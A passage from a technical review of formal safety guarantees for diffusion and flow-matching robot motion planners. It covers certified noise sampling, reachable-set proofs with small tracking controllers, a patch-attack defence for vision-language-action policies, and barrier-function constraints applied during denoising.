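Giacomarra, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models*, use these tools to find noise draws that provably lead to good plans. They leave the trained network as it is and change only the distribution from which it draws its noise. For one fixed start, the procedure is as follows:

1. Pick a noise draw at random and improve it by following the gradient of the STL score.
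2. Place a box around it that extends 0.01 in each direction along every coordinate, and use auto_LiRPA to check that every draw in the box satisfies the formula.
3. If the proof succeeds, widen the box by 0.005 on every side and try again. Stop when the proof fails or the box runs into another one, and keep the largest box that passed.
4. Repeat from other random draws, to obtain up to five boxes for a diffusion model.
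5. To generate a plan, choose a box with a probability proportional to its share of the original noise distribution. Then draw each noise number from a normal distribution cut off at the sides of the box.

The last step never has to discard a draw. It also preserves the relative likelihood of any two draws inside the boxes.

The team tested both diffusion models and generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which run their network once per plan. The tasks were to cross a U-shaped maze, turn left at a crossroads, reach a goal among obstacles and fly a drone over a city. A classical sampling-based planner supplied the training paths. The table gives the share of generated plans that satisfied the formula, where "guided" means that the program improved each draw by gradient search but proved nothing about it:

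| Task | Generator | Unmodified | Guided | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Diffusion | 26% | 87% | 100% |
| Crossroads | Diffusion | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| Obstacles | Diffusion | 9% | 56% | 100% |
| Maze | GAN | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Crossroads | GAN | 27% | 72% | 100% |
| Obstacles | GAN | 11% | 96% | 100% |
| City | GAN | 47% | 99% | 100% |

The unmodified generators' figures on the crossroads task are low partly because the formula requires a left turn, while the generators also learned to go straight on and turn right. No such mismatch explains the obstacle results, since every training path avoided the obstacles. About nine in ten generated plans still violated the formula, because the generators interpolated between the routes they had learned.

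The team greatly simplified the setup to make the diffusion proofs feasible. The model took six deterministic DDIM steps, and its plans had 15 to 17 two-dimensional positions, fewer than the GAN's plans had in the maze and crossroads tasks. The team also relaxed the formulas, because the gradient search otherwise failed to find plans that satisfied them. They used CROWN to compute bounds because interval arithmetic gave bounds that were too loose to use.

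Even so, a single verification pass took about 120 minutes for the diffusion model and two minutes for the GAN. A diffusion model needs as many noise values as its plan has coordinates, whereas a GAN can use fewer. The drone's plans had 30 positions in three dimensions, so a diffusion model would have needed 90 noise values, as well as more denoising steps, and the team could not run that experiment. They report that verification time grows exponentially with the model's complexity and the number of noise values.

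### What "probability 1" refers to

Giacomarra and colleagues state that the modified generator satisfies the formula with probability 1. This probability applies to noise drawn from the proved boxes, not to the original noise distribution, under which 91% of the diffusion model's plans in the obstacle task violated the formula.

The boxes can cover an extremely small part of that distribution. A maze plan has 17 positions, so the diffusion model uses 34 noise numbers. A standard normal number has a probability of about 0.008 of falling within 0.01 of zero, so the probability that all 34 do is 0.008³⁴, or roughly 5 × 10⁻⁷². A box centred on zero has the highest probability of any box this size. Around a typical draw, the density is more than 20 million times lower.

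Giacomarra and colleagues do not report how large their boxes became. The increments and the time per pass do show what larger boxes would cost:

| Half-width of the box | Largest possible share of the original probability | Passes | Time at 120 minutes per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁷² | 1 | 2 hours |
| 0.1 | 4 × 10⁻³⁸ | 19 | 38 hours |
| 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 199 | 17 days |

Every plan from a small box still satisfies the formula, so small boxes are not a safety problem in themselves, but they limit variety. Unless the generator's output changes very sharply with the noise there, all the draws in a box of half-width 0.01 give nearly the same plan, and five such boxes offer little more variety than five stored plans. The searches for diffusion also tended to lead to the same regions of noise repeatedly.

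In the team's timings, getting 200 acceptable diffusion plans took an average of 15 seconds by checking each plan from the original model, and 2 seconds with the certified model. That saves 0.065 seconds per plan, so the time saved exceeds the two hours needed for one verification pass after about 110,000 plans from the same start.

The certified generator does have an advantage when time is short, because its first plan is always acceptable. With the unmodified model in the obstacle task, 20 draws in a row would all fail about 15% of the time. But the proof covers only one starting point, and a robot that replans every second starts each plan from a new one. Each would need its own boxes unless a method could prove the formula for a range of starting points at once, which Giacomarra and colleagues name as their next goal.

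### Training a policy for the verifier

Certified guidance searches an already trained generator for parts that a verifier can handle. Huang and colleagues instead train a policy so that the verifier can compute tight bounds on how much a robot's commands change when its camera shifts slightly. They consider shifts of up to one degree of rotation about each axis and one millimetre of movement along each, which is closer to slow drift than to the effect of someone knocking the camera.

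The image encoder is too large for zonotope propagation to give a useful bound, so the team froze it and started verification after it. Two ResNet18 networks, one for each camera, turn the images into 1,024 numbers, and a fixed linear layer compresses these to 32. The rest of the policy takes the 32 numbers, the state of the arm and a code for the task, carries out one flow step, and outputs ten successive commands of seven numbers each.

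Unlike most flow-matching policies, this one starts its flow from the encoded observation instead of random noise. The proof therefore doesn't have to account for different noise samples, but the policy can give only one output for each observation. The team also had to replace the network's smooth activation functions with ReLUs, and an input-dependent normalisation layer with one that acts as a fixed linear map.

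During training, the program places a box around the 32 numbers and passes it through the rest of the policy as a zonotope. The width of the zonotope that comes out, relative to the size of the commands, is $\rho$. The training loss adds a penalty whenever the average width in a batch exceeds a target $r$:

$$\text{loss} = \text{imitation error} + w\,\max(0,\ \bar\rho - r)$$

The weight $w$ rises while the width is above the target and falls when it is below. The box extends 0.24 in each direction along every coordinate. The team chose this size because 95% of held-out camera shifts changed the 32 numbers by at most 0.24.

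They compared this method with three others on one simulated task, in which an arm puts a bowl in a drawer and closes it. Ordinary fine-tuning only imitates the demonstrations. Consistency training also rewards similar commands for the original and shifted views, and adversarial training penalises the largest change that a gradient attack can find inside the box. Each method had three training runs:

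| Training method | Median 99% radius | Proved width divided by strongest attack found |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.191 | 933 |
| Consistency | 0.201 | 935 |
| Adversarial | 0.138 | 1,224 |
| Set-based | 0.111 | 16 |

The radius is a conformal bound on the largest change in any motion command. It comes from 200 simulated starts, each with one random camera shift. The bound held in at least 99% of cases on 100 further starts. Set-based training gave the smallest radius in every run.

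The last column shows how loose the proof is. The true range of the commands lies between the strongest attack found and the proved width, so a ratio of 16 leaves a lot of uncertainty and a ratio of 933 makes the proof useless. Adversarial training reduced the effect of attacks but didn't help the verifier, because it penalises only the points that an attack finds. The width penalty acts on the verifier's estimate for the entire box.

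Even the best proof here is too weak to use on its own. For the set-based policies, the proved intervals had half-widths of 1.7 to 3.3, depending on the run. Commands to the simulated arm range from −1 to 1, so for at least one command the proved interval typically covers every possible value. The strongest attacks changed the commands by only 0.10 to 0.19.

### The step that has no proof

The zonotope calculation is deterministic, but it starts from the 32 numbers, and nobody has proved that every camera shift within one degree and one millimetre keeps those numbers inside the box. Huang and colleagues instead measured how often the numbers stayed inside, which was for all 100 test starts in one of the three runs but only 76 in another. The team identifies the missing step as a proved link from camera position to the 32 numbers, which would allow a deterministic guarantee.

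Their final guarantee therefore comes from conformal calibration, which needs no zonotopes. For a new start and a new random camera shift, the probability is at least 99% that the shift changes no motion command by more than the calibrated radius. When the team calibrated the proved bounds in the same way, the median result for set-based training was about 1.9, far looser than the 0.111 they obtained by measuring the commands directly. The formal method helps here by training a steadier policy, and the evidence that the policy is steadier is statistical.

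The guarantee also concerns the difference between the commands the policy gives with a perfectly placed camera and those it gives with a shifted one. If the policy would hit the post with a perfectly placed camera, a small radius means that it will give almost the same commands with a shifted one. Marzari and colleagues call this kind of analysis step-wise because it examines a policy's output in a given state, not the motion that follows. The score uses stored states from earlier runs, 16 for each of the 200 starts, so it does not include positions that the robot would reach only because its camera had shifted.

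The method also reduces policies' ability to complete tasks. Huang and colleagues called a policy capable if it succeeded in at least 85% of trials both with and without camera shifts. All three set-based policies met this standard on the bowl task. In a separate experiment on ten tasks, with one training run each, set-based training produced a capable policy on three tasks. The comparison method, which trained on randomly shifted and rotated images, did so on one.

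Across the ten tasks, the radius with set-based training was typically half that of the comparison method. Some of that reduction may come from policies that had become worse at their tasks. On a task with two groceries and a basket, the radius fell from 0.132 to 0.048, but success with an unshifted camera also fell from 60% to 30%. On the bowl task, the only one where both policies were capable, the set-based radius was slightly larger.

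Compressing the images to 32 numbers was essential. When the team applied the width penalty to all 1,024 numbers, the best policy succeeded in about half of its trials, and policies with tighter targets never succeeded.

### The distance to deployed generators

The velocity networks in Huang and colleagues' policies range from two layers of 512 units to four layers of 1,024, or roughly four million weights. The largest is well beyond the few hundred units that Nath and colleagues give as the usual limit for verified controllers, although the bounds are still loose. The flow-matching component of π∗0.6 is about 200 times larger, with 860 million parameters, and many deployed generators take five or ten flow steps where Huang and colleagues' policy takes one. None of these figures includes the image encoder.

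*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of size by running the policy many times instead of analysing its weights. It protects the policy against an attacker who can change anything inside a small square of the camera image. The defence uses a grid of overlapping masks, at least one of which completely hides the square wherever it is. The policy first predicts its commands with one mask in place, then predicts them again with each of the masks added as a second one.

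If all these predictions agree with the first to within a tolerance, the robot carries out the commands from the first. One of the second masks must have hidden the attacker's square, so those commands are close to a prediction that the attacker could not influence. This argument is deterministic and applies to any pattern inside the square. It works for a network of any size, and the team used it on π0, π0.5 and OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters. But with an 8-by-8 grid of masks, each accepted set of commands takes at least 65 runs of the policy, and the search can take more than 4,000.

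Under patch attacks in simulation, the defended π0.5 succeeded in 90.75% of trials, and in 76.5% of trials it succeeded with every set of commands certified. The figures for π0 were 83.5% and 61.75%. On a physical arm, π0.5 succeeded in nine of ten trials without an attack, four under attack, and six under attack with the defence. In three of those six, every set of commands was certified.

The team set the tolerance using runs without an attack, and made it so tight that up to half of such runs may fail the test. A looser tolerance would certify more runs but let the commands differ more from the unattacked prediction. The choice of noise may also matter for policies that start from random noise. If two masked predictions use different draws, one may pass the post on the left and the other on the right, and the test would fail even without an attack.

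The certificate guarantees that the commands are consistent. It implies success only if consistent commands always complete the task, which the team assumes. This assumption is doubtful for the robot and the post. If the post looks small in the image, one of the masks may hide it completely. A policy that relies on seeing the post would then change its plan and fail the test, while a policy that ignores the post could pass the test and drive into the post.

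## Formal proofs about the motion that carries out a sampled plan

A developer can leave the generator's network out of the proof by fixing one plan it has produced and proving that the robot can follow that plan safely. Whether it can do so depends on the robot's physics and on the controller that keeps the robot on the plan, which can be a very small network.

The proof covers only this sampled plan, not the others the generator might produce. But it applies to the executed motion, including the effects of disturbances that a proof about the plan alone ignores.

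### Why the robot needs a controller

Suppose the robot follows a stored plan that passes 1 m to the left of the post. It may start up to 10 cm to one side of the plan, and its wheels may slip up to 2 cm sideways in each of the 16 steps. If it repeats the planned commands without correcting its position, these errors can add up to 0.10 + 16 × 0.02 = 0.42 m. It still clears the post, but it can miss the goal, where the specification allows an error of only 0.3 m.

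Now add a controller that removes a fifth of the sideways error $e$ at every step:

$$|e_{k+1}| \le 0.8\,|e_k| + 0.02$$

If the error is at most 0.10 m before a step, it is at most 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10 m after it. The robot therefore stays within 0.10 m of the plan however long the plan is, and both parts of the specification hold.

Unlike linear relaxation, interval arithmetic does not keep track of how the correction depends on the error, so its bound after 16 steps is 3.6 m.

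### SaGe-MP's tracking network

Nath and colleagues built their method, SaGe-MP, on this idea. Their controller is a neural network with fewer than 100 units, and in several experiments it had two hidden layers of eight units each. At each step it receives the differences between the robot's current state and the next few states in the plan, and outputs a command. To train it, the team simulated the robot over short stretches and penalised both distance from the plan and violations of the state and command limits.

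A single controller network can follow plans from more than one kind of planner. A controller trained only on plans from a neural ordinary differential equation (a network that outputs a velocity at each position) also followed waypoints from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose vision-language model that produced them from a picture of the scene and written instructions.

For the proof, the team writes out the entire run as one long calculation. With $p_k$ for the planned states, $\pi$ for the controller and $w_k$ for the disturbance, each step is

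$$x_{k+1} = f\big(x_k,\ \pi(p_{k+1}-x_k,\ \dots,\ p_{k+N}-x_k),\ w_k\big)$$

and the calculation repeats it 100 times. The planned states are constants. Only the starting state and the disturbances vary, each within a stated box. A controller with 16 hidden units appears 100 times, which makes 1,600 units in total, however many millions of parameters the generator has.

The program auto_LiRPA then bounds the state at every step by linear functions of the starting state and all the disturbances so far. This gives a box for each step that is guaranteed to contain the robot. Bounding the whole run at once takes more computation than drawing a new box after each step, but it avoids the error that each new box adds. Splitting the starting box into smaller ones tightens the bounds further. The plan passes if every box avoids the obstacles and the last one lies inside the goal region.

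The controller has to be small for this to work. When Nath and colleagues tried larger networks, tracking improved and the true reachable set shrank, but the computed set grew. For a neural planner with three layers of 256 units, the computed set grew uncontrollably even though the actual trajectories stayed close together.

### A library of proved plans

A single proved plan would make the robot take the same route every time. To keep some of the generator's variety, SaGe-MP builds a library in advance:

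1. Sample a plan from the generator and discard it if it hits an obstacle or misses the goal.
2. Compute the reachable set of the robot following that plan.
3. Store the plan if the whole set is safe and ends in the goal region. Otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat until the library is large enough.

When the robot has to move, the generator produces a fresh plan as usual. The program compares it with every plan in the library by adding up the squared distances between corresponding states. The robot always follows the nearest library plan instead of the fresh one.

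If half of the generator's plans pass to the left of the post, the robot still goes left about half the time. If a new plan runs into the post, the program replaces it with the nearest safe plan, on one side or the other. Because this choice jumps from one route to the other, the argument that a continuous generator with two routes must sometimes hit the post does not apply.

The safety proof also holds whatever the generator outputs. An attacker who altered the camera image could influence which library plan the robot follows, but could not make it follow a plan outside the library. This protection depends on the robot getting its own position and the obstacles' positions from a source the attacker cannot tamper with.

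Replacing a sampled plan with the nearest library plan changes the robot's behaviour. The generator may have planned a detour around a wet patch that the camera showed on the floor, and the library plan may go straight through it. The proof would still hold because nobody listed the wet patch as an obstacle. The replacement affects unusual plans most. If the generator sometimes plans a third route but no plan on that route passed the proof, the robot never takes it.

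### How many plans to draw

Nath and colleagues bound how many plans a developer must draw for the replacement to make little difference. Take a particular fresh plan, and let $p$ be the probability that another draw from the generator lands close to it. After $C$ independent draws, the chance that none has landed close is $(1-p)^C$, which is at most $e^{-pC}$. To keep that chance below $\alpha$, it is enough to have

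$$C \ \ge\ \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{p}$$

How close the draw must be to the fresh plan depends on the error $\varepsilon$ that the developer will accept in the executed motion. If changing the plan by some distance can change the motion by up to $L$ times that distance, the draw must be within $\varepsilon/L$ of the fresh plan.

For a 5% chance of failure, $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is about 3. If one draw in 100 lands close enough, the developer needs 300 draws. The table adds the time for proving them one after another, using the proof times that the team measured for two simulated quadcopters:

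| Probability of a close draw | Draws needed | Flat quadcopter, 123 s per proof | 3D quadcopter, 36 min per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 12 minutes | 3.6 hours |
| 1% | 300 | 10 hours | 7.5 days |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 43 days | 2 years |

The first row applies if any plan on the same side of the post counts as close. The last row might apply if the route is rare or the developer wants a near-exact match. Running proofs in parallel or skipping plans that fail the initial collision check would shorten these times.

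The theorem concerns how closely the robot's behaviour matches its generator's, not whether it is safe. If the library is too small, the match is worse, but every stored plan is still safe. The theorem assumes that there are no disturbances and that every plan close to the fresh one would pass the proof, so it does not guarantee a close match near an obstacle, where some neighbouring plans fail.

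### What the tests found

The main comparison used a simulated quadcopter that moves in a vertical plane, with six state variables and one round obstacle in a space 5 m by 5 m:

| Planner | Plans sampled | Safe as raw plans | Safe with the tracking controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 126 | 78.5% | 94.4% |
| Flow matching | 108 | 68.5% | 81.5% |

The team proved that the robot is always safe when it follows a library plan from the same set of starting positions. The controller accounts for only part of that improvement. About seven of the 126 diffusion plans were still unsafe with the controller, because accurately following an unsafe plan is still unsafe. SaGe-MP reaches 100% by rejecting such plans. The difference was greatest for Gemini's plans around a set of obstacles, where only 16% of the 50 plans were safe with the controller alone.

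In another test, the team simulated a flight past an obstacle a million times and found seven collisions. A single reachable-set calculation also indicated a possible collision, because the computed set overlapped the obstacle. An overlap alone is inconclusive, but here the simulations confirmed the danger. A developer who ran only 10,000 simulations would probably have seen no collisions, whereas SaGe-MP would have rejected the plan.

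Nath and colleagues also tested a learned safety filter on a simulated wheeled robot. The filter uses a barrier function, which is meant to stay non-negative as long as the robot is safe. The filter overrides any command that could make the function negative. The robot stayed safe in only 46.4% of 1,000 runs. They attribute this to the training, which enforces the barrier condition only at sampled states and leaves gaps between them.

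The proofs took from about one minute to 36 minutes on a desktop computer:

| Simulated robot | Model of its motion | Time covered | Proof time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | Known equations | 10 s | 101 s |
| Wheeled robot | Learned network | 10 s | 52 s |
| Flat quadcopter, 6 state variables | Known equations | 5 s | 123 s |
| Flat quadcopter, 6 state variables | Learned network | 5 s | 60 s |
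| 3D quadcopter, 12 state variables | Known equations | 5 s | 2,153 s |

The learned models look faster, but for the flat quadcopter the proof covered a starting box only a third as wide, with smaller disturbances.

### What the proof assumes

The proof applies to the robot only to the extent that the model of its motion is accurate. If the model is a learned network, the proof is about that network. In these experiments, the networks were trained on data generated from the known equations, so the results do not show how well a proof about a model fitted to a real machine would carry over to that machine. A physical wheeled robot stayed inside its computed sets in two demonstrations, which provides some evidence from hardware.

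The developer also has to state the largest disturbance in advance, and a stronger gust of wind would void the guarantee. The 3D quadcopter may start up to 10 cm off in each direction, but the proof assumes that its initial speed, tilt and rotation are known exactly, although a real drone is never perfectly still. These strict starting conditions also make it difficult to switch plans in mid-flight, since the drone would have to match the new plan's starting conditions at that moment.

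The sets cover only the time steps, so obstacles need a margin for the motion between steps. A quadcopter flying at 2 m/s travels 10 cm in one 0.05-second step.

Obstacles must also be known, but not when the proofs are computed. The reachable set depends on the plan, the controller and the physics, so if an obstacle moves, the developer can keep the sets and repeat only the collision check. In a test with many plans covering a large area of starting positions, rechecking took about 0.12 seconds, which is fast enough to do before each run. After the recheck, however, the robot may have no safe plan left in its library.

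### Searching for a plan with a diffusion policy

A stored library suits a robot that repeats similar tasks in a familiar place. In an unfamiliar building, the robot has to find a new plan. Hassidof, Jurgenson and Solovey (2025), in *Train-Once Plan-Anywhere Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Diffusion Trees*, use a learned generator to suggest moves and a classical search to check them. Their method, DiTree, builds on RRT, a planner that grows a tree of reachable states from the start:

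1. Pick a random point and find the state in the tree nearest to it.
2. Give the policy that state, a map of the nearby obstacles and a target, which is usually the goal and sometimes a random point.
3. Run the suggested commands through a model of the robot's motion.
4. Add the resulting path to the tree if it is free of collisions. Otherwise discard it.

The search ends when a branch reaches the goal. Ordinary RRT works the same way but picks its commands at random, which wastes many attempts on a robot with complicated dynamics.

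The team trained the policy in one maze and tested it in 15 scenarios on unfamiliar maps, with 20 trials per scenario and a limit of two minutes. One robot was a simulated car with six state variables, and the other was a four-legged machine with 29. SST, in the table, is another classical tree planner:

| Method | Car: found a collision-free path | Four-legged robot: found a collision-free path |
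|---|---|---|
| RRT | 45.0% | 0% |
| SST | 47.3% | 0% |
| Same policy without the tree | 46.0% | 7.3% |
| DiTree | 73.3% | 35.7% |

The policy without the tree was also checked for collisions, and it started again after each one until time ran out. DiTree's advantage therefore comes from being able to continue from a promising partial path. But in one corridor, DiTree found a path for the car in only 10% of trials, while the other three methods always succeeded. Most of its tree had grown into positions from which the car could no longer turn towards the goal.

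### What the search guarantees

From classical planning, DiTree inherits the collision check and probabilistic completeness. Hassidof and colleagues prove that after $k$ samples, the probability of having found a path is at least

$$1 - a\,e^{-bk}$$

for some positive constants $a$ and $b$, as long as a path with some clearance exists. Nobody knows the constants for a given maze, so the theorem sets no deadline. With the two-minute limit, the car found no path in more than a quarter of trials.

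The proof also requires that small changes in state or command not cause abrupt changes in the robot's motion, which is doubtful for a robot whose feet strike the ground. Finally, the policy must have *full support*, meaning that it has some chance of suggesting commands close to any given ones. The team argues that diffusion and flow models meet this condition because they start from normally distributed noise, which can take any value, and transform it smoothly and reversibly.

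That argument is weaker for the version they tested, which takes a single flow step to save time. In the single-number calculation for the post, the ideal velocity at the start is $-a$, so one full step takes every noise value $a$ to zero. An ideal one-step policy would therefore always suggest the average of the demonstrated moves. A trained network is not ideal, and the random targets add variety, but this doesn't guarantee full support. Hassidof and colleagues mention adding a little random noise to the output as a simple remedy for generators that lack full support.

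Coarse suggestions don't reduce safety, because the check rejects the bad ones. Using one flow step gave the best overall results, since the planner could try more branches in the same time. The same shortcut could be dangerous in a policy that controls a robot directly.

The DiTree paper calls the planner's solutions provably safe, but the check applies to a simulated path. It assumes that all obstacles are known, that a set of spheres approximates the robot's shape well, and that the model of the robot's motion is accurate. An experiment with a real car tested the last assumption. The researchers planned ten paths around a sharp corner with DiTree and ten with RRT, using a standard car model not adjusted to the vehicle. All 20 paths were collision-free in the simulator. A conventional controller then drove the car along smoothed versions of them.

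The car hit an obstacle on eight of the ten RRT paths and on none of the DiTree paths. It strayed 0.5 m from the RRT paths on average and 0.28 m from the DiTree paths. DiTree had learned from demonstrations that kept away from walls, so its paths left more room for error. That extra room is useful, but the check does not enforce it, and ten runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 26%.

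SaGe-MP could supply the missing step, because its proof works for plans from any source. A developer could pass a DiTree path to a small tracking controller and compute the robot's reachable set before it moves. Each proof takes about a minute or more, so this would be practical only for a robot that can wait that long.

### The size of controllers in current proofs

Other work on closed-loop proofs uses controllers of a similar size. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe an annual comparison in which four verification programs work on 12 shared problems, each with a neural network controlling a physical system. These are some of the networks:

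| Problem | Hidden units | What the program must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 100 | The car keeps a safe distance for 5 s after the car ahead slows down |
| Cart with a rotating arm | 60 | The cart reaches a target region within 5 s |
| Steered vehicle | 500 | The vehicle reaches a target region within 10 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Nine networks of 100 | The aircraft avoids a near miss |

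The vehicle's network has a single hidden layer of 500 units, so it has only about 3,500 weights, while the flow-matching component of π∗0.6 has 860 million. The organisers used the same 12 problems in 2025, so the comparison reflects improvements in the programs more than growth in the networks.

A separate competition covers neural networks with no physical system attached. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round, which again compared programs on scalability and speed. Success in this competition does not transfer directly to robots. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can be robust at every step and still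 become unsafe as small errors build up over a long run. They also note that there are no standard benchmarks for proofs over many steps for policies trained by reinforcement learning.

According to Manganaris and colleagues, most demonstrations of methods that propagate sets of states use small simulated systems, such as quadcopters and simplified cars.

Researchers have made faster progress on handling more state variables and reducing computation time. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (Shen and Chou, 2026) redesigned the calculation for graphics cards, which work best on large arrays of fixed size. It describes each set by a linear formula plus a box for the remaining error, for both the physics and the networks. On a neural model of motion with 288 hidden units and random, untrained weights, the program was about 100 times faster than a standard implementation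 of CROWN and gave only slightly looser sets.

It took 0.2 seconds to compute the reachable set of six linked quadcopters, with 72 state variables in total, over 100 steps. In the position coordinates, the set was on average 1.37 times as wide as the range covered by 100,000 simulations. A single quadcopter with 12 state variables took 0.14 seconds, compared with 36 minutes for SaGe-MP's 3D quadcopter on the same type of graphics card. The calculations are not equivalent, because the swarm test covered two seconds instead of five and varied only the starting state, while SaGe-MP also allowed a disturbance at every step. Even so, the difference in speed is large enough to suggest that a robot could eventually compute such a proof for each new plan.

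Long runs are still a problem. When Shen and Chou made the runs for a quadcopter's neural controller five times longer, 42% of the computed sets became infinitely large. Splitting the starting set reduced this to 24% and cut the typical volume of the finite sets from 18.6 to 6.2 times that of the sampled range.

They also used the program to plan for a real robot that pushes a T-shaped block. The planner generates many candidate action sequences, computes a reachable set for each and penalises those whose sets are unsafe or too large. The sets are valid for the learned model of the block, and Shen and Chou suggest widening them by a conformal bound on the model's error. The penalty is only one term in a score that also rewards progress, so the planner can still choose a sequence with an unsafe set. A developer who wants a guarantee has to reject such sequences outright.

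## Safety constraints imposed while the trajectory is being sampled

Rejecting unsafe plans takes time, and a robot in an awkward position may have to reject many in a row. Several research groups instead alter the denoising steps so that they produce a plan that avoids obstacles. Most of these groups use barrier functions.

### A speed limit that depends on distance

A barrier function $b$ is non-negative in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For a robot approaching a wall, the distance $d$ to the wall will do. A robot that starts safe stays safe if it always obeys the condition

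$$\dot b \ \ge\ -\alpha\, b$$

where $\dot b$ is the rate of change of $b$ and the gain $\alpha$ sets how quickly the robot may use up its margin. If the robot approaches at speed $v$, then $\dot b = -v$, and the condition becomes $v \le \alpha d$. With a gain of 1 per second, a robot 0.5 m from the wall may approach at no more than 0.5 m/s. At 0.1 m, the limit is 0.1 m/s. The robot can get ever closer to the wall but never reaches it.

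Real controllers act in steps, so the gain can't be too high. With quarter-second steps and a gain above 4 per second, the robot could obey the limit at the start of a step and still hit the wall before the step ends.

To enforce the condition, a program takes the command $u_{\text{nom}}$ that the planner wants and finds the closest command that is allowed:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla b \cdot u \ \ge\ -\alpha\, b$$

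Here $u$ is a velocity and $\nabla b$ points in the direction in which $b$ increases fastest. This is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. If the planner proposes a velocity of 0.8 m/s towards the wall and 0.3 m/s along it, the program reduces the speed towards the wall to 0.5 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged.

The guarantee holds only if the robot can always carry out at least one allowed command. A robot approaching the wall at the maximum allowed speed must brake at 0.5 m/s² when it is 0.5 m away, so a robot that cannot brake that hard will exceed the limit. The barrier function must also be correct, and the learned one in the tests by Nath and colleagues was not. The methods below mostly use hand-written formulas.

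### Barriers across the denoising steps

*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies this condition to the waypoints, the positions in a plan, as they move during denoising. At each denoising step, the network outputs a move for every waypoint. A quadratic program then changes these moves as little as possible so that each waypoint satisfies the barrier condition. Time in the condition is denoising time, which runs from pure noise to the finished plan.

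The waypoints start as noise, so some start inside the obstacle, where $b$ is negative. The condition forces $b$ to rise there. Over $N$ steps with gain $\varepsilon$, the violation shrinks to at most $e^{-\varepsilon N}$ of its initial size. For the post, $b$ is the distance from its centre minus 0.5 m, so $b$ starts at −0.4 m for a waypoint 0.1 m from the centre. If $\varepsilon N$ is 5, up to 2.7 mm of that violation may remain at the end.

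The violation gets very small but may not reach zero, and some plans in the 2023 experiments ended with violations of less than a millionth of a unit. The version published in 2025 removes this remaining violation by enforcing the condition for a slightly larger obstacle. Adding 3 mm to the obstacle would put the example waypoint about 0.3 mm outside the true boundary.

The result holds for a network of any size because the quadratic program can override every move the network outputs. Xiao and colleagues tested SafeDiffuser in a maze with two forbidden regions that were not accounted for in the training data. An ordinary diffusion planner went deep into both, while the final waypoints from every version of SafeDiffuser stayed outside. The benchmark score fell only slightly, from 1.60 for the ordinary planner to between 1.52 and 1.59. Solving the quadratic program raised the time per denoising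 step from 6 to about 106 milliseconds, but a direct formula for the solution cut this to 7.

However, the theorem covers only the final waypoints, not the motion between them, and it does not require that a robot be able to drive from one to the next. Xiao and colleagues leave the motion between waypoints to a lower-level controller with its own barrier functions, and their 2023 version lists the gap between planning and control as a limitation.

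### Waypoints stuck on the wrong side

A trajectory can satisfy the barrier condition at every waypoint and still collide between them. Suppose the barrier pushes one waypoint to the left edge of the forbidden circle and the next to the right edge, directly opposite. Both satisfy the condition because each is exactly 0.5 m from the centre of the post, but the straight line between them goes through the middle of the post. The robot would also have to cover 1 m in a quarter of a second.

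Once a waypoint is outside the obstacle, the basic method keeps it outside, even early in denoising when the plan is still mostly noise. If the rest of the plan later goes left around the obstacle, a waypoint on the right cannot cross over to join it. Xiao and colleagues call this a local trap. In the maze, every plan from the basic method had at least one trapped waypoint.

Two variants loosen the condition early in denoising. The relaxed version lets waypoints violate it with a penalty, but phases out this allowance before denoising ends. The time-varying version starts with a weaker constraint and gradually tightens it, as if the obstacle grew to its full size during denoising. Both let waypoints cross the obstacle early on. The share of plans with a trapped waypoint fell to between 36% and 48%.

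Yang, Jang and Han (2025) argue in *SafeFlowMatcher* that the intermediate plans need no constraints because no robot executes them. Their method first takes a single flow step without a safety constraint, which gives a rough but complete path. It then refines this path over further steps, applying the barrier condition to each waypoint. Since most of the waypoints are already on one route, few get stuck on the wrong side of an obstacle. The network's influence fades during the refinement so that it doesn't distort the path near the end.

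They also use a stronger condition, under which a waypoint reaches the safe region in a finite time. If refinement runs from time 0 to 1 and the condition takes full effect at $t_w$, the waypoint is safe by

$$t_w + \frac{(\delta - b)^{1-\rho}}{\varepsilon\,(1-\rho)}$$

where $b$ is its barrier value at $t_w$, $\delta$ is a safety margin, and $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1. For the waypoint with $b = -0.4$, a margin of 1 cm, $\rho = 0.5$ and $t_w = 0.5$, a gain of about 2.6 is enough to finish in time.

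In 100 maze trials, SafeFlowMatcher produced no traps, and every waypoint kept the required margin. In their own runs of SafeDiffuser, Yang and colleagues found traps in 69% to 100% of plans, depending on the version. They define a trap more broadly than the SafeDiffuser paper does, counting any large jump between neighbouring waypoints. SafeFlowMatcher took 0.023 seconds to produce a plan with four refinement steps, compared with 1.208 seconds for SafeDiffuser.

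The plan is more coherent, but the guarantee still applies only to waypoints. In later tests with a simulated one-legged hopping robot, Jang, Yang and Han found that the plans from both methods stayed within a height limit, but the robot exceeded it in 85% of runs with SafeDiffuser and 99% with SafeFlowMatcher. Neither theorem covers the robot's departures from the plan, which are caused by its balance and its contact with the ground.

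### Certifying the drive that follows from a plan

Ku and Lyu (2026), in *PC-Diffuser*, apply the barrier condition in real time, to a simulated drive along the plan. Their program does the following at each denoising step:

1. Estimate the clean plan from the current noisy one.
2. Simulate a steering controller that follows this plan in a simplified car, known as a bicycle model.
3. At each moment of the drive, keep the steering and choose the speed closest to the planned one that satisfies the barrier condition.
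4. Add noise to the corrected path and continue denoising.

The modelled car can therefore drive the path. With one of the compared methods, the car swerved into another lane to avoid a collision. Correcting only the speed also prevents this.

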